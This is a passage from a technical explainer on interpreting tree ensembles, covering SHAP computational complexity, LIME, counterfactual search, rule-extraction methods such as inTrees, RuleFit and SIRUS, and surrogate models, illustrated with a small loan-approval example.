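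Random forests avoid this complication because their output, whether an average of leaf shares or a share of votes, is already a probability. If the method explains the final class instead, the output is 1 or 0, so the attributions for an applicant at 0.51 add up to the same total as those for an applicant at 0.99.

| Output explained | What the attributions add up to | Exact cost with many trees |
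|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees: log-odds score | score minus average score | polynomial |
| Boosted trees: probability | probability minus average probability | #P-hard |
| Random forest: average of leaf shares, or vote share | probability minus average probability | polynomial |
| Predicted class | 1 or 0, minus the share of cases given that class | #P-hard |

Recalibration changes the score that the attributions describe. Platt scaling on the log-odds multiplies every attribution by the same factor and shifts the baseline, so the ranking of the attributions stays the same if the factor is positive. Isotonic regression turns the score into a series of steps, so the attributions can't be adjusted with a single factor and a shift.

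### Why some outputs are harder to explain

The computational complexities in the table explain how TreeSHAP can run in polynomial time even though computing Shapley values for ensembles is #P-hard. The two results concern different outputs. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. The average of a sum of trees is the sum of their averages, so one can treat each tree separately.

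This shortcut does not work for a majority vote. In the lender's forest, one tree votes yes for people with a steady job and low debt, another for people with a guarantor, and a third for everyone. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the trees vote yes 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, so the average vote share is 58%, however much the trees overlap. But because the third tree always votes yes, the forest approves anyone whom either of the first two approves. The share of people approved, here 62.5%, therefore depends on how often those two trees vote yes for the same person. With hundreds of trees, keeping track of all the overlaps makes the problem hard, and Bassan and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard for majority and weighted votes.

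The logistic function has a similar effect, because its average depends on the whole distribution of the sum. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values for the probabilities of a logistic regression is #P-hard. Boosted trees with one split each can represent any logistic regression on yes/no features, so computing SHAP values for their probabilities is at least as hard.

TreeSHAP's speed, even on a single tree, depends partly on how it fills in unknown features. Computing the conditional version exactly from the training rows is #P-hard, so Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no change to the path-dependent algorithm would let it do this in polynomial time.

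Software can approximate how much each feature contributes to a boosted-tree model's predicted probability. Lundberg and colleagues compare the applicant with one background row at a time, compute the log-odds attributions, and rescale them to add up to the difference in probability. If two features add 3 and 1 to a log-odds of 0, rescaling gives them 0.36 and 0.12, while the exact attributions are 0.35 and 0.13.

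The same approach can explain a model's loss, which is useful for finding errors after deployment. Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through a hospital's data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the loss attributed to the "room 6" feature changed clearly when the swap began.

### Faster algorithms and a challenge to Shapley rankings

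Recent work has sped up TreeSHAP considerably. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduced one algorithm for both the path-dependent and background-data versions. Liu and colleagues' FastPD processes the background rows once and reuses the result for every prediction, so it can use far more rows than interventional TreeSHAP normally does. FastPD also computes interactions of any order.

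*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) writes the Shapley value another way. It takes a feature's expected effect when each of the other features is known with probability p, then averages that effect over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the loan tree, debt ratio's expected effect is −0.4 − 0.1p, which averages −0.45. For larger trees the effect is a more complicated polynomial in p, but evaluating it at eight well-chosen values of p gives the average accurately enough in practice.

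On 12 XGBoost models, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For the largest image model, it explained 1,000 predictions in 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. It computed interactions between pairs of features up to 58 times faster. In trees deeper than 32 levels, TreeSHAP became numerically unstable because it subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, while the new method stayed accurate. XGBoost's developers have merged the version for ordinary processors into the library. Users still get path-dependent values, which depend on the order of the tests.

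*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speedups of 15 to 30 times over the standard SHAP software on ensembles up to 100 levels deep. It was also two to four times faster than Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier fast method. Numerical error is another reason to replace Linear TreeSHAP. Li and colleagues found its error to be up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of their own algorithm.

Li and colleagues also question whether Shapley values rank features well. They want a ranking whose top features alone produce a high prediction and whose bottom features alone produce a low one. They prove that no attribution method that adds up across models, as SHAP does, can guarantee this. With 20 features, the model has an expected output for each of over a million subsets, and 20 numbers can't preserve all that information. Their alternative searches directly for a good division of the features and did significantly better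 on the standard tests of such rankings. The improvement is not surprising, because those tests measure nearly the same thing that the method optimizes, but it does show that Shapley values, which are meant to divide credit, can be a poor guide to which few features are enough to produce a high prediction.

### LIME fits a line to nearby predictions

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's predictions, not access to its trees, so it can explain a probability as easily as a log-odds score. It creates many variations of the applicant's data and computes the model's probability for each. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities by weighted least squares, with more weight on variations closer to the original, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

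LIME's result depends on which variations it happens to draw, especially for trees, whose output changes in steps. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.40, the loan tree predicts 1 if the debt ratio is at most 0.36 and 0 otherwise. Suppose LIME varies only the debt ratio, draws 0.34, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46, and gives the outer two half the weight of the inner two. The fitted line then falls by 0.68 for every 0.1 increase in the debt ratio. If it draws 0.37, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.43 instead, every prediction is 0 and the line is flat, so the debt ratio appears not to matter.

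Drawing thousands of samples makes LIME's result steadier, but it still depends on how widely the samples are spread and how quickly their weights fall with distance. LIME also fits a line, which describes a step poorly however many samples it uses. Shapley values estimated by sampling also vary by chance. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates for one kidney-disease data set would take almost two days of processor time, and over three years for interactions.

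### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that crosses the threshold

A counterfactual tells the applicant what would have led to a different decision. Formally, it is the case x′ closest to the original x for which the model's score reaches the threshold. "Closest" needs a definition, and a common choice is to divide each change by the range of its column. Incomes in the loan table range from 22 to 90 and debt ratios from 0.15 to 0.52, so these are the smallest single changes that move the applicant to another leaf:

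| Change | Share of the column's range | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to just above 35 | 7% | 0.5 |
| Debt ratio from 0.40 to 0.36 | 11% | 1.0 |

If the lender approves loans with a probability of at least 0.5, the counterfactual is a higher income. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.6, the income change is no longer enough and the counterfactual becomes a lower debt ratio. All three versions give the same attributions at either threshold. The path-dependent version gives debt ratio three times as much weight as income, although at a threshold of 0.5 the smaller change needed for approval is in income.

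Recalibration can have the same effect as moving the threshold. If it lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.45 and the lender keeps the threshold at 0.5, the applicant again needs a lower debt ratio. If Platt scaling halves the log-odds of a boosted-tree model, a threshold of 0.5 is unaffected, but reaching a recalibrated probability of 0.8 requires an original probability of 0.94. A lender that recalibrates a model without adjusting the threshold can therefore change the advice rejected applicants receive, even though the trees are the same.

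The example also shows why constraints matter. With a debt ratio of 0.40, the applicant pays 12 a year toward debt on an income of 30. If income rose to 33.4 and the payments stayed the same, the debt ratio would fall below 0.36 and the predicted probability would be 1.0. The table omits this easier change because it treats income and debt ratio as independent.

### Exact and approximate search

In 2015, Cui and colleagues proposed an exact search for an ensemble's closest counterfactual using integer programming, which optimizes over whole-number variables. Such a program chooses one leaf in each tree so that a single applicant could reach all of them and their values add up to at least the threshold. For boosted trees, a probability threshold of 0.8 means the total log-odds score must be at least 1.39. Among the qualifying combinations, the program finds the one that needs the smallest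 change to the applicant's features.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduces a faster version of this approach. The method finds provably closest counterfactuals within seconds, even for large ensembles, and needs orders of magnitude less computation than earlier exact methods. It can also account for links between features, rule out changes a person can't make, such as becoming younger, and avoid unusual combinations of values.

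*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces a method based on constraint programming, which searches by ruling out impossible values, and compares it with three other kinds of exact solver on ten data sets. It also extends one existing solver, which handled only forests that count votes, to forests that average probabilities and to boosted trees.

An ensemble divides the space of possible applicants into boxes and makes the same prediction everywhere within a box, so the closest counterfactual is the nearest point in any box with a different label. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) also saves time by indexing these boxes once in advance, and can then find exact counterfactuals fast enough for interactive use.

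Approximate methods are not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. One such method, *FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019), replaces the trees' abrupt steps with smooth probabilities so that it can search by gradient descent. Its counterfactuals were significantly closer to the original cases than those of other methods designed for tree ensembles.

An exact counterfactual is guaranteed to hold only for the model it was computed from. If the loan tree is retrained without applicant H, it tests only income. Someone who had followed a counterfactual from the old tree and lowered their debt ratio to 0.36, but still earned 30, would be rejected again.

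## How are rules taken from the trees of an ensemble?

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one prediction at a time. Most rule extraction methods instead try to replace the whole ensemble with a short set of rules taken from the paths in its trees. They list the paths, shorten them, score each rule by its error, coverage and length, select a few, and combine those into a model that can predict by itself. Most of these methods score and fit the rules on the true labels, so they use the ensemble's conditions but not its predicted probabilities.

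### Three trees from the loan table

Consider a forest of three small trees. The debt tree is the original loan tree. The income tree is the one grown without applicant H, with a single test on income. The age tree could choose only between age and region at its root, and then split the younger applicants by debt ratio. The debt and age trees used all ten loans. Together the trees have eight paths from root to leaf, scored here on the true outcomes of all ten loans:

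| Tree | Conditions | Prediction | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | debt ratio ≤ 0.36 | repaid | 50% | 0% |
| Debt | debt ratio > 0.36, income ≤ 35 | not repaid | 30% | 0% |
| Debt | debt ratio > 0.36, income > 35 | repaid (tie) | 20% | 50% |
| Income | income ≤ 35 | not repaid | 30% | 0% |
| Income | income > 35 | repaid | 70% | 14% |
| Age | age > 51 | repaid | 20% | 0% |
| Age | age ≤ 51, debt ratio ≤ 0.36 | repaid | 30% | 0% |
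| Age | age ≤ 51, debt ratio > 0.36 | not repaid | 50% | 20% |

Some of these conditions are unnecessary. Without its condition on debt ratio, the debt tree's rule for "not repaid" still makes no errors and becomes the same as the income tree's rule. Dropping the condition on income instead would raise the error to 20%, so that condition stays. Simplifying all the paths this way leaves five different rules, each with a single condition.

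### inTrees builds an ordered list

Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, decides which conditions to drop by computing the relative increase in error. If a rule has error E₀, and error E₋ᵢ without condition i, the increase is

(E₋ᵢ − E₀) / max(E₀, s)

where s is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method goes through the conditions from last to first and removes any whose increase is below a threshold such as 0.05.

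It then builds an ordered list in which the first matching rule gives the prediction. At each step it adds the rule with the lowest error on the remaining rows, breaking ties by higher coverage and then by fewer conditions. It then removes the rows that rule covers and rescores the other rules. The candidates at every step include a default rule, which matches every row and predicts the most common class among those remaining. The list ends when the default rule is selected.

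In the loan example, "debt ratio at most 0.36: repaid" comes first, because it has the highest coverage of the three rules without errors. Among the other five applicants, "income at most 35: not repaid" makes no errors. That leaves D and H, for whom every matching rule is wrong half the time, so the default rule wins because it has no conditions. If it resolves the tie as "repaid", the finished list is:

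1. If the debt ratio is at most 0.36, predict repaid.
2. Otherwise, if income is at most 35, predict not repaid.
3. Otherwise, predict repaid.

Deng tested inTrees on a simulated game in which a team wins if it includes exactly one of two particular players out of 20. A forest of 100 trees trained on 100 games produced 1,835 different conditions, which inTrees reduced to a three-rule list that matches the winning condition exactly. One rule correctly predicted a loss when both key players were absent, but it also required an irrelevant player to be absent. Pruning that requirement raised the rule's coverage from 7% to 22% without adding errors.

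The lists had significantly lower error than a single decision tree on 13 of 20 real data sets and significantly higher error on five. On tic-tac-toe positions, error fell from 9.4% with the tree to 0.2% with the list, but on data about horses it rose from 16.4% to 19.7%. Deng did not compare the lists with the forests they came from.

inTrees uses only the true labels. It even replaces the prediction in each leaf with the most common class among all the training rows that satisfy the conditions, because each tree saw only part of the data. Putting error first also has a drawback. A rule that covers ten rows without a mistake ranks above one that covers 500 rows with one mistake. If the true repayment rate for the ten is 80%, they still have an 11% chance of all repaying, so among thousands of candidate rules, some will look perfect by luck. Deng removes rules below a minimum coverage, such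 as 1%, to limit this.

### RuleFit puts the rules into a regression

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced RuleFit, which turns each rule into a feature that is 1 if a case satisfies the rule's conditions and 0 if not. It takes a rule from every node below the root, not just the leaves, so a tree with t leaves gives 2(t − 1) rules. The three loan trees give ten rules, and 500 trees with 64 leaves each would give 63,000.

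RuleFit then fits a linear model to these features with the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values:

minimize Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, a₀ + Σₖ aₖrₖ(xᵢ)) + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

Here rₖ(xᵢ) is 1 if row i satisfies rule k, aₖ is the rule's coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty that makes many coefficients exactly zero.

Suppose the only rules are "debt ratio at most 0.36" and "income at most 35", the labels are 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. Without a penalty, the constant is 0.5 and the coefficients are +0.5 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the coefficients shrink to +0.40 and −0.33. With λ = 3, the income rule drops out and the debt rule keeps a coefficient of 0.2. The income rule drops out first because it covers only three loans, so removing it adds less error. Friedman and Popescu did not rescale the rules to equal variance, partly because the penalty then falls more heavily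 on rules that cover very few rows or nearly all of them, which makes the model less variable.

The yᵢ in the formula are the true labels, so RuleFit does not use the ensemble's probabilities either. For two classes, Friedman and Popescu used labels of −1 and 1 with a form of squared error, which gives a score rather than a probability. Versions based on logistic regression give probabilities.

### Node harvest averages observed frequencies

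A RuleFit coefficient is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on which other rules are in the model. In *Node harvest*, Meinshausen (2009) restricts the weights so that every prediction is an average of outcomes in groups of training rows. The method starts with about 1,000 nodes from a forest, usually with at most two features each, and solves

minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σ_g w_g μ_g)², where the inner sum covers the nodes that contain row i

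Here μ_g is the mean outcome of the training rows in node g, which for two classes is the share in class 1. No weight w_g may be negative, and for each training row, the weights of the nodes that contain it must add up to 1. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. Most of the weights in the solution are zero, although the formula does not limit the number of nodes.

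The prediction for a new case is the weighted average of the means of the nodes that contain it. In one example, Meinshausen predicted the warming in 250 runs of a climate model from 29 of its settings. Only 14 of 1,000 nodes received a weight above zero. A new run fell into five of them, whose means ranged from 1.94 to 2.30 degrees. The weighted average of these means was 2.01 degrees.

Nodes that contain the same training rows can contain different new cases. In the loan table, "income at most 35" and "debt ratio above 0.36 and income at most 35" both contain A, B and C, and node harvest keeps one of the two at random. Suppose a new applicant has an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 0.20, and the node for debt ratios up to 0.36 and the node for A, B and C both have weight 1. If the method kept the shorter condition, the applicant belongs to both nodes and gets a repayment probability of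 (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If it kept the longer condition, the applicant belongs only to the low-debt node and gets a probability of 1.

Node harvest computes its node means from the true labels, so its probabilities are averages of observed frequencies, not of the forest's predictions. Meinshausen found that node harvest performs well on noisy data, while RuleFit often predicts better when the signal is strong.

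### SIRUS keeps the paths that recur

RuleFit and node harvest can produce quite different rules when someone runs them twice on the same data, because the trees are random. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, look for rules that survive this randomness. They grow a large forest and measure how often each path occurs:

p(path) = (number of trees that contain the path) / (number of trees)

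The method keeps the paths whose frequency exceeds a threshold p₀, then removes any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) adapts the method to regression.

Two trees rarely choose the same threshold for a numeric feature, so few paths would recur in an ordinary forest. SIRUS therefore allows splits only at a few quantiles of each feature, typically those that divide the rows into ten equal parts. That leaves at most nine thresholds per feature. Bénard and colleagues report that this hardly affects accuracy.

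For example, suppose a forest consists of trees with one split each, and each tree chooses between two randomly drawn features of the loan table. Ignoring differences between samples, half of the trees split on debt ratio, a third on income and a sixth on age. With p₀ = 0.3, SIRUS keeps the rules on debt ratio and income. Each rule has one output for cases that satisfy it and another for the rest:

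| Rule | If satisfied | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio ≤ 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Income ≤ 35 | 0.0 | 0.86 |

Each rule outputs a share of the true labels, and the predicted probability is the unweighted average of these outputs. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.40 and an income of 30, the two rules output 0.2 and 0, so the predicted probability is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. The classification version of SIRUS optimizes nothing after growing the forest, whereas the regression version fits non-negative weights for the rules.

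SIRUS produced seven rules from data on 887 *Titanic* passengers. When Bénard and colleagues ran it on different parts of the data, an average of five or six of the seven rules were the same. SIRUS had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a random forest.

However, plain averaging pulls the probabilities toward the middle. One of the rules gives women in first or second class a survival rate of 95%. For such a woman traveling without parents or children on a ticket costing more than £10.50, the seven outputs are 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, which average 64%. The AUC does not measure this shift, so anyone who needs the probabilities should recalibrate them.

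### Choosing the best set of rules

RuleFit and node harvest select whole paths, so rules from deep trees stay long. Liu and colleagues, whose 500 boosted trees predicted household income, developed a method for regression that chooses the rules and their lengths together. It can end a rule at any node of a tree, and it solves

minimize ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼrⱼ(xᵢ))² + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ², subject to Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ ≤ K

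The variable zⱼ is 1 if the method selects node j and 0 otherwise, and only selected nodes can have a nonzero weight wⱼ. As in node harvest, μⱼ is the mean true outcome in the node. The method can't select both a node and one of its descendants. The constant γ limits the size of the weights. K limits the number of rules if every aⱼ is 1, or the total number of conditions if aⱼ is the depth of node j.

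They also proved a bound on the error. With high probability, the mean squared difference between the extracted model and the true function is at most a constant times the sum of two parts. One is the error of the best model that satisfies the same limit (plus a small term from the penalty on the weights). The other is roughly

σ²KD log(enp) / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise, D is the maximum depth of the trees, n is the number of rows, p is the number of features, and e is the base of natural logarithms. With more rows, the extracted model therefore approaches the best one that the ensemble's rules allow. Limiting total depth removes the factor D, but K conditions buy fewer rules than a budget of K rules does. The bound applies to the training rows' feature values and leaves its constants unspecified, so it describes how the error scales, not how large it is.

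The guarantee holds only for the exact solution or one provably close to it. The exact algorithm took 1.7 seconds for 100 trees of depth three and 1,000 rows, and almost an hour for 500 trees of depth four and 10,000 rows. A general-purpose solver didn't finish even the smaller problem in three hours. The accuracy results below come from a faster approximate algorithm, which lacks the guarantee.

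On 25 regression data sets, Liu and colleagues extracted 10 to 25 rules from boosted trees. Their rules had a higher R² than those from FIRE, the best earlier method they tested, by about 8% for trees of depth three, 20% for depth five and 50% for depth seven. This supports their argument that shortening the rules matters most when the trees are deep. With ten rules, the median loss was about 10% of the full ensemble's R². On the household-income data, ten rules reached an R² of 0.50, close to the full ensemble's 0.55.

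They also predicted how long 21,023 patients would stay in intensive care. Ten rules had an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for 1,000 boosted trees and 0.21 for a single tree. The rules can be read as a scorecard, in which having more than 21 different diagnoses, for instance, adds 1.86 days to the average stay and having seven or fewer subtracts 0.85. A doctor reading them can ask whether all those diagnoses were known on the first day, a possible problem that would be hard to spot in 1,000 trees.

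### Rules that do not overlap

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, instead require that each training row satisfy exactly one selected rule, as in a single tree. Their integer program is

maximize λ Σⱼ φⱼzⱼ − (1 − λ) Σⱼ ξⱼzⱼ

with a limit on the number of rules. The loss ξⱼ is the number of training rows that rule j misclassifies, or its mean squared error in regression. The stability φⱼ measures how many of its splits also appear in the ensemble's other rules, and λ balances the two.

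In the loan forest, D and H always fall into the same leaf, so every valid selection makes exactly one mistake, and the choice between them depends on stability. With a limit of three rules, the most stable selection is the debt tree's three leaves, because the other trees share more of its splits.

Bonasera and Carrizosa compared the method with three others, using forests of 500 trees. They allowed 15 rules for regression and four for classification:

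| Method | Squared error, 22 regression data sets | Rules used | Accuracy, 14 two-class data sets | Rules used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 0.44 | 8.4 | 80% | 4.0 |
| RuleFit | 0.43 | 10.2 | 79% | 3.2 |
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 11.5 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Node harvest | 0.45 | 8.0 | 68% | 2.5 |

The regression outcomes were standardized, so always predicting the mean would score about 1. The average ranks in regression did not differ significantly overall, and in classification only node harvest was clearly worse. Comparing rule counts favors SIRUS somewhat, because each of its rules also has an output for cases that don't satisfy it. The trees in these forests had a depth of only two or three, and the results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that the choice of method matters least at such depths.

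The integer program calculates its losses from the true labels, and its rules do not necessarily reproduce the forest's predictions. In classification, the predicted class differed from the forest's in 11% of cases, compared with 5% for SIRUS. If a new case satisfies several rules, the method applies the one with the highest coverage. If it satisfies none, the method predicts the most common class, or the average outcome in regression.

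### One tree that equals the forest everywhere

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) describes how to find a born-again tree, the smallest single tree that predicts the same class as the ensemble for every possible input. The tree is built to match the forest's predicted classes, not its probabilities or the true labels.

The trees' thresholds divide the possible applicants into cells with constant predictions. Dynamic programming solves the problem for small boxes of cells first and reuses the answers for larger ones. If the forest predicts one class throughout a box, the box needs one leaf. Otherwise, the minimum number of leaves is

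leaves(box) = smallest value of leaves(left part) + leaves(right part)

over all the thresholds that divide the box.

The loan forest splits debt ratio at 0.36, income at 35 and age at 51. These three thresholds make eight cells and 27 possible boxes. The smallest tree equivalent to the forest has three leaves and makes the same predictions as the inTrees list, because the forest's majority vote matches the debt tree in all eight cells. The list matches the forest partly by luck, because inTrees never checks the forest's predictions.

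A tree that reproduced the forest's probabilities would have to be larger, with six leaves, because averaging the leaf shares gives six different values. These range from 0.07 for a young applicant with high debt and low income to 1.0 for one with low debt and high income.

Vidal and Schiffer proved that finding the smallest tree that matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard. Twenty features with one threshold each already give 3²⁰ boxes, or about 3.5 billion. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that the running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster heuristic also finds a tree that matches everywhere, but it may not be the smallest.

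Even the smallest single tree equivalent to a forest can be enormous. The earlier forest of 21 trees, each voting yes if a different feature is present, has 42 leaves in total. An equivalent single tree needs 705,432 leaves, because every path must continue until 11 features have been found present or 11 absent. Forests trained on real data needn't require such large trees, but born-again trees often contain many regions that contribute little to classifying actual cases. Pruning those regions makes the tree easier to read, but it is then no longer guaranteed to match the forest everywhere.

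### BELLATREX explains one case with a few paths

In *BELLATREX*, Dedja, Nakano and colleagues (2022) explain each prediction with at most three of the paths that the case takes through the trees, rather than describing the whole forest. They choose paths whose combined prediction is close to the forest's. Of the methods here, only this one fits its explanation to the forest's predicted probability.

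The method first keeps the 20, 50 or 80 trees, out of 100, whose predictions for the case are closest to the forest's. It describes each tree's path by how often it tests each feature, optionally giving more weight to tests near the root. It then groups similar paths into one, two or three clusters and shows the most central path of each. The combined prediction is the average of these paths' predictions, weighted by cluster size. Dedja and colleagues try different numbers of trees and clusters for each case and keep the combination with the highest fidelity,

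1 − |forest's probability − combined prediction|

This needs no labels, so the method can tune itself on the very case it explains.

For a 30-year-old applicant with a debt ratio of 0.40 and an income of 50, the debt, income and age trees give repayment probabilities of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, which average 0.57. The debt tree's probability is the closest to this average. Used alone, its path gives the explanation "if the debt ratio is above 0.36 and income is above 35, the repayment probability is 0.5", with a fidelity of 0.93.

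This explanation doesn't show how much the trees disagree. It keeps only trees that predict values close to the forest's average of 0.57, although the predictions of all the trees ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. Clustering makes the paths differ in the features they use, but not necessarily in what they predict. Fully grown trees cause a different problem, because each one predicts 0 or 1. If 60 of 100 trees predict 1, the forest predicts 0.6, but the 20 trees closest to 0.6 all predict 1, so their combined prediction is 1. Dedja and colleagues stopped splitting groups of fewer than five rows, which reduces this problem.

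On 24 two-class data sets, the AUC of these combined predictions did not differ significantly from the forest's and was significantly higher than a single tree's. BELLATREX ranked above SIRUS and the other methods tested, but the comparison is uneven because BELLATREX needs the full forest to explain each case, while a SIRUS model predicts without it. A hospital could print the SIRUS rules on a card, but with BELLATREX it would have to run all 100 trees for every patient.

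## How are rules learned from an ensemble's predicted probabilities?

Methods such as inTrees and SIRUS take their rule conditions from the ensemble's own trees. A surrogate model learns only from the ensemble's predictions, so the same procedure works for a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network. The rules it produces depend on which cases the analyst runs through the ensemble and on whether the surrogate learns from predicted classes or predicted probabilities.

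### Training a surrogate

The analyst chooses a set of cases, runs them through the ensemble, and trains a small tree or rule list on the ensemble's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, note that this can make the small model much more faithful to the large one. Mairhöfer and colleagues call the approach "oracle coaching", with the forest as the oracle. The ensemble usually stays in use. In *Concept Tree*, for example, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) use the black box to classify cases and the surrogate tree to explain the classifications. When a foundation model is distilled into trees, however, the trees replace the foundation model.

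Any method for growing trees can be used to learn the rules. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that solvers for optimal trees and rule lists can also take the ensemble's predictions as labels, which gives the best match to those predictions for a given size.

The analyst then measures fidelity on fresh cases, because a tree can overfit an ensemble's predictions just as it can overfit true outcomes. For classes, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree. For probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the mean squared difference, while *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The squared Hellinger distance gives a gap between 0.01 and 0.05 about ten times as much weight as one between 0.48 and 0.52, whereas the mean squared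 difference weights them equally.

### Classes or probabilities as the target

Suppose one feature divides the cases into four groups of equal size, and the ensemble gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the predicted classes are no, no, yes and yes. A tree trained on these classes splits between the second and third groups. Both leaves are then pure, so the tree stops splitting.

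A regression tree trained on the probabilities uses the split that reduces squared error the most. If each group counts as one row, the total squared error around the mean of 0.5 is 0.41. The middle split reduces this by 0.22, while splitting off either the group at 0.05 or the group at 0.95 reduces it by 0.27. The tree therefore splits off one of these extreme groups first and the other next.

| Surrogate | Outputs for the four groups | Agreement on class | Mean squared difference |
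|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on classes, two leaves | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.116 |
| Trained on probabilities, two leaves | 0.05, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 75% | 0.034 |
| Trained on probabilities, three leaves | 0.05, 0.50, 0.50, 0.95 | 75% | 0.0002 |

If the lender has to explain why it refused a loan, it should train on classes, because its decision changes between 0.48 and 0.52. The classes should come from the threshold the lender uses; at 0.8, only the last group would count as a yes. If the lender sets interest rates by risk, it should train on probabilities, because the two middle groups should pay about the same rate.

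Most published surrogate trees are trained on predicted classes. Mairhöfer and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on the forest's predicted classes in classification and on its predicted values only in regression. When a tree is trained on classes, the confidence of its leaves is easy to misread. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) explain in *REASONX* that a surrogate leaf's confidence estimates how often the black box gives the same prediction, not how often the outcome occurs. In the example, the right-hand leaf of the tree trained on classes has a confidence of 100%, although the ensemble's average probability there is 0.74.

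Log-odds are a better target than probabilities when differences between small probabilities matter. Suppose four groups of card payments have fraud probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.60. On either scale, a tree with three leaves first separates the two low groups from the two high ones. On the probability scale, it then splits 0.50 from 0.60. On the log-odds scale, it instead splits 0.001 from 0.02, a twentyfold difference in risk. Log-odds also suit surrogates that add up weighted terms, as they suit boosted trees. The analyst first has to cap any probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

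In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical models, some of them tree models, and wrote a formula to imitate each one. Its formulas were off by an average of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. An error of 0.126 turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.53, or 0.020 into 0.023. The tree models were easier to describe than the neural networks, although the researchers had expected them to be the hardest. The language model's formulas were faithful but not easy to read, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's.

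### Turning probabilities into labels for rule mining

Another option is to label each case as high, low or uncertain according to its probability and then mine rules for each label. The forest of three loan trees from the previous section can give an applicant six different repayment probabilities. Here they are with two choices of cut-offs:

| Debt ratio | Income | Age | Probability | Cut-offs 0.2 and 0.8 | Cut-offs 0.4 and 0.6 |
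|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0.36 | > 35 | any | 1.00 | high | high |
| > 0.36 | > 35 | > 51 | 0.83 | high | high |
| ≤ 0.36 | ≤ 35 | any | 0.67 | uncertain | high |
| > 0.36 | > 35 | ≤ 51 | 0.57 | uncertain | uncertain |
| > 0.36 | ≤ 35 | > 51 | 0.33 | uncertain | low |
| > 0.36 | ≤ 35 | ≤ 51 | 0.07 | low | low |

With the strict cut-offs, the rule for "low" requires a debt ratio above 0.36, an income of at most 35 and an age of at most 51. With the looser cut-offs, it no longer includes the age condition, and one of the rules for "high" shrinks from "debt ratio at most 0.36 and income above 35" to "debt ratio at most 0.36". Looser cut-offs give shorter rules that cover more people, but they also give the same label to applicants with predicted probabilities of 0.67 and 1.00.

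If the uncertain cases were discarded before mining, "income above 35" would separate high from low perfectly under the strict cut-offs. But the rule would also label an applicant with low income and low debt as low, although the forest gives that person a probability of 0.67. Keeping "uncertain" as a third label prevents this mistake.

*CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system, assigns labels of this kind to an XGBoost model's recalibrated default probabilities. It labels a borrower low risk below 0.15, medium risk from 0.15 to 0.30, and high risk at 0.30 or above. These bands only organize the output. The system's decision threshold is 0.23, which falls inside the medium-risk band, so two medium-risk borrowers can receive opposite predictions. Anyone who mined rules for "medium risk" would therefore learn little about who is predicted to default.

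A threshold can also apply to a whole rule. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) describes a framework that works with any model that can estimate conditional probabilities. It first checks that a combination of feature values is plausible enough, then uses the model to estimate the probability of another value given that combination, and applies a threshold at each step. This avoids labeling cases one by one, but the model has to estimate probabilities for incomplete cases. An ordinary tree ensemble needs some way to fill in the missing features first, which raises the same choices as in TreeSHAP.

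### Which cases to ask about

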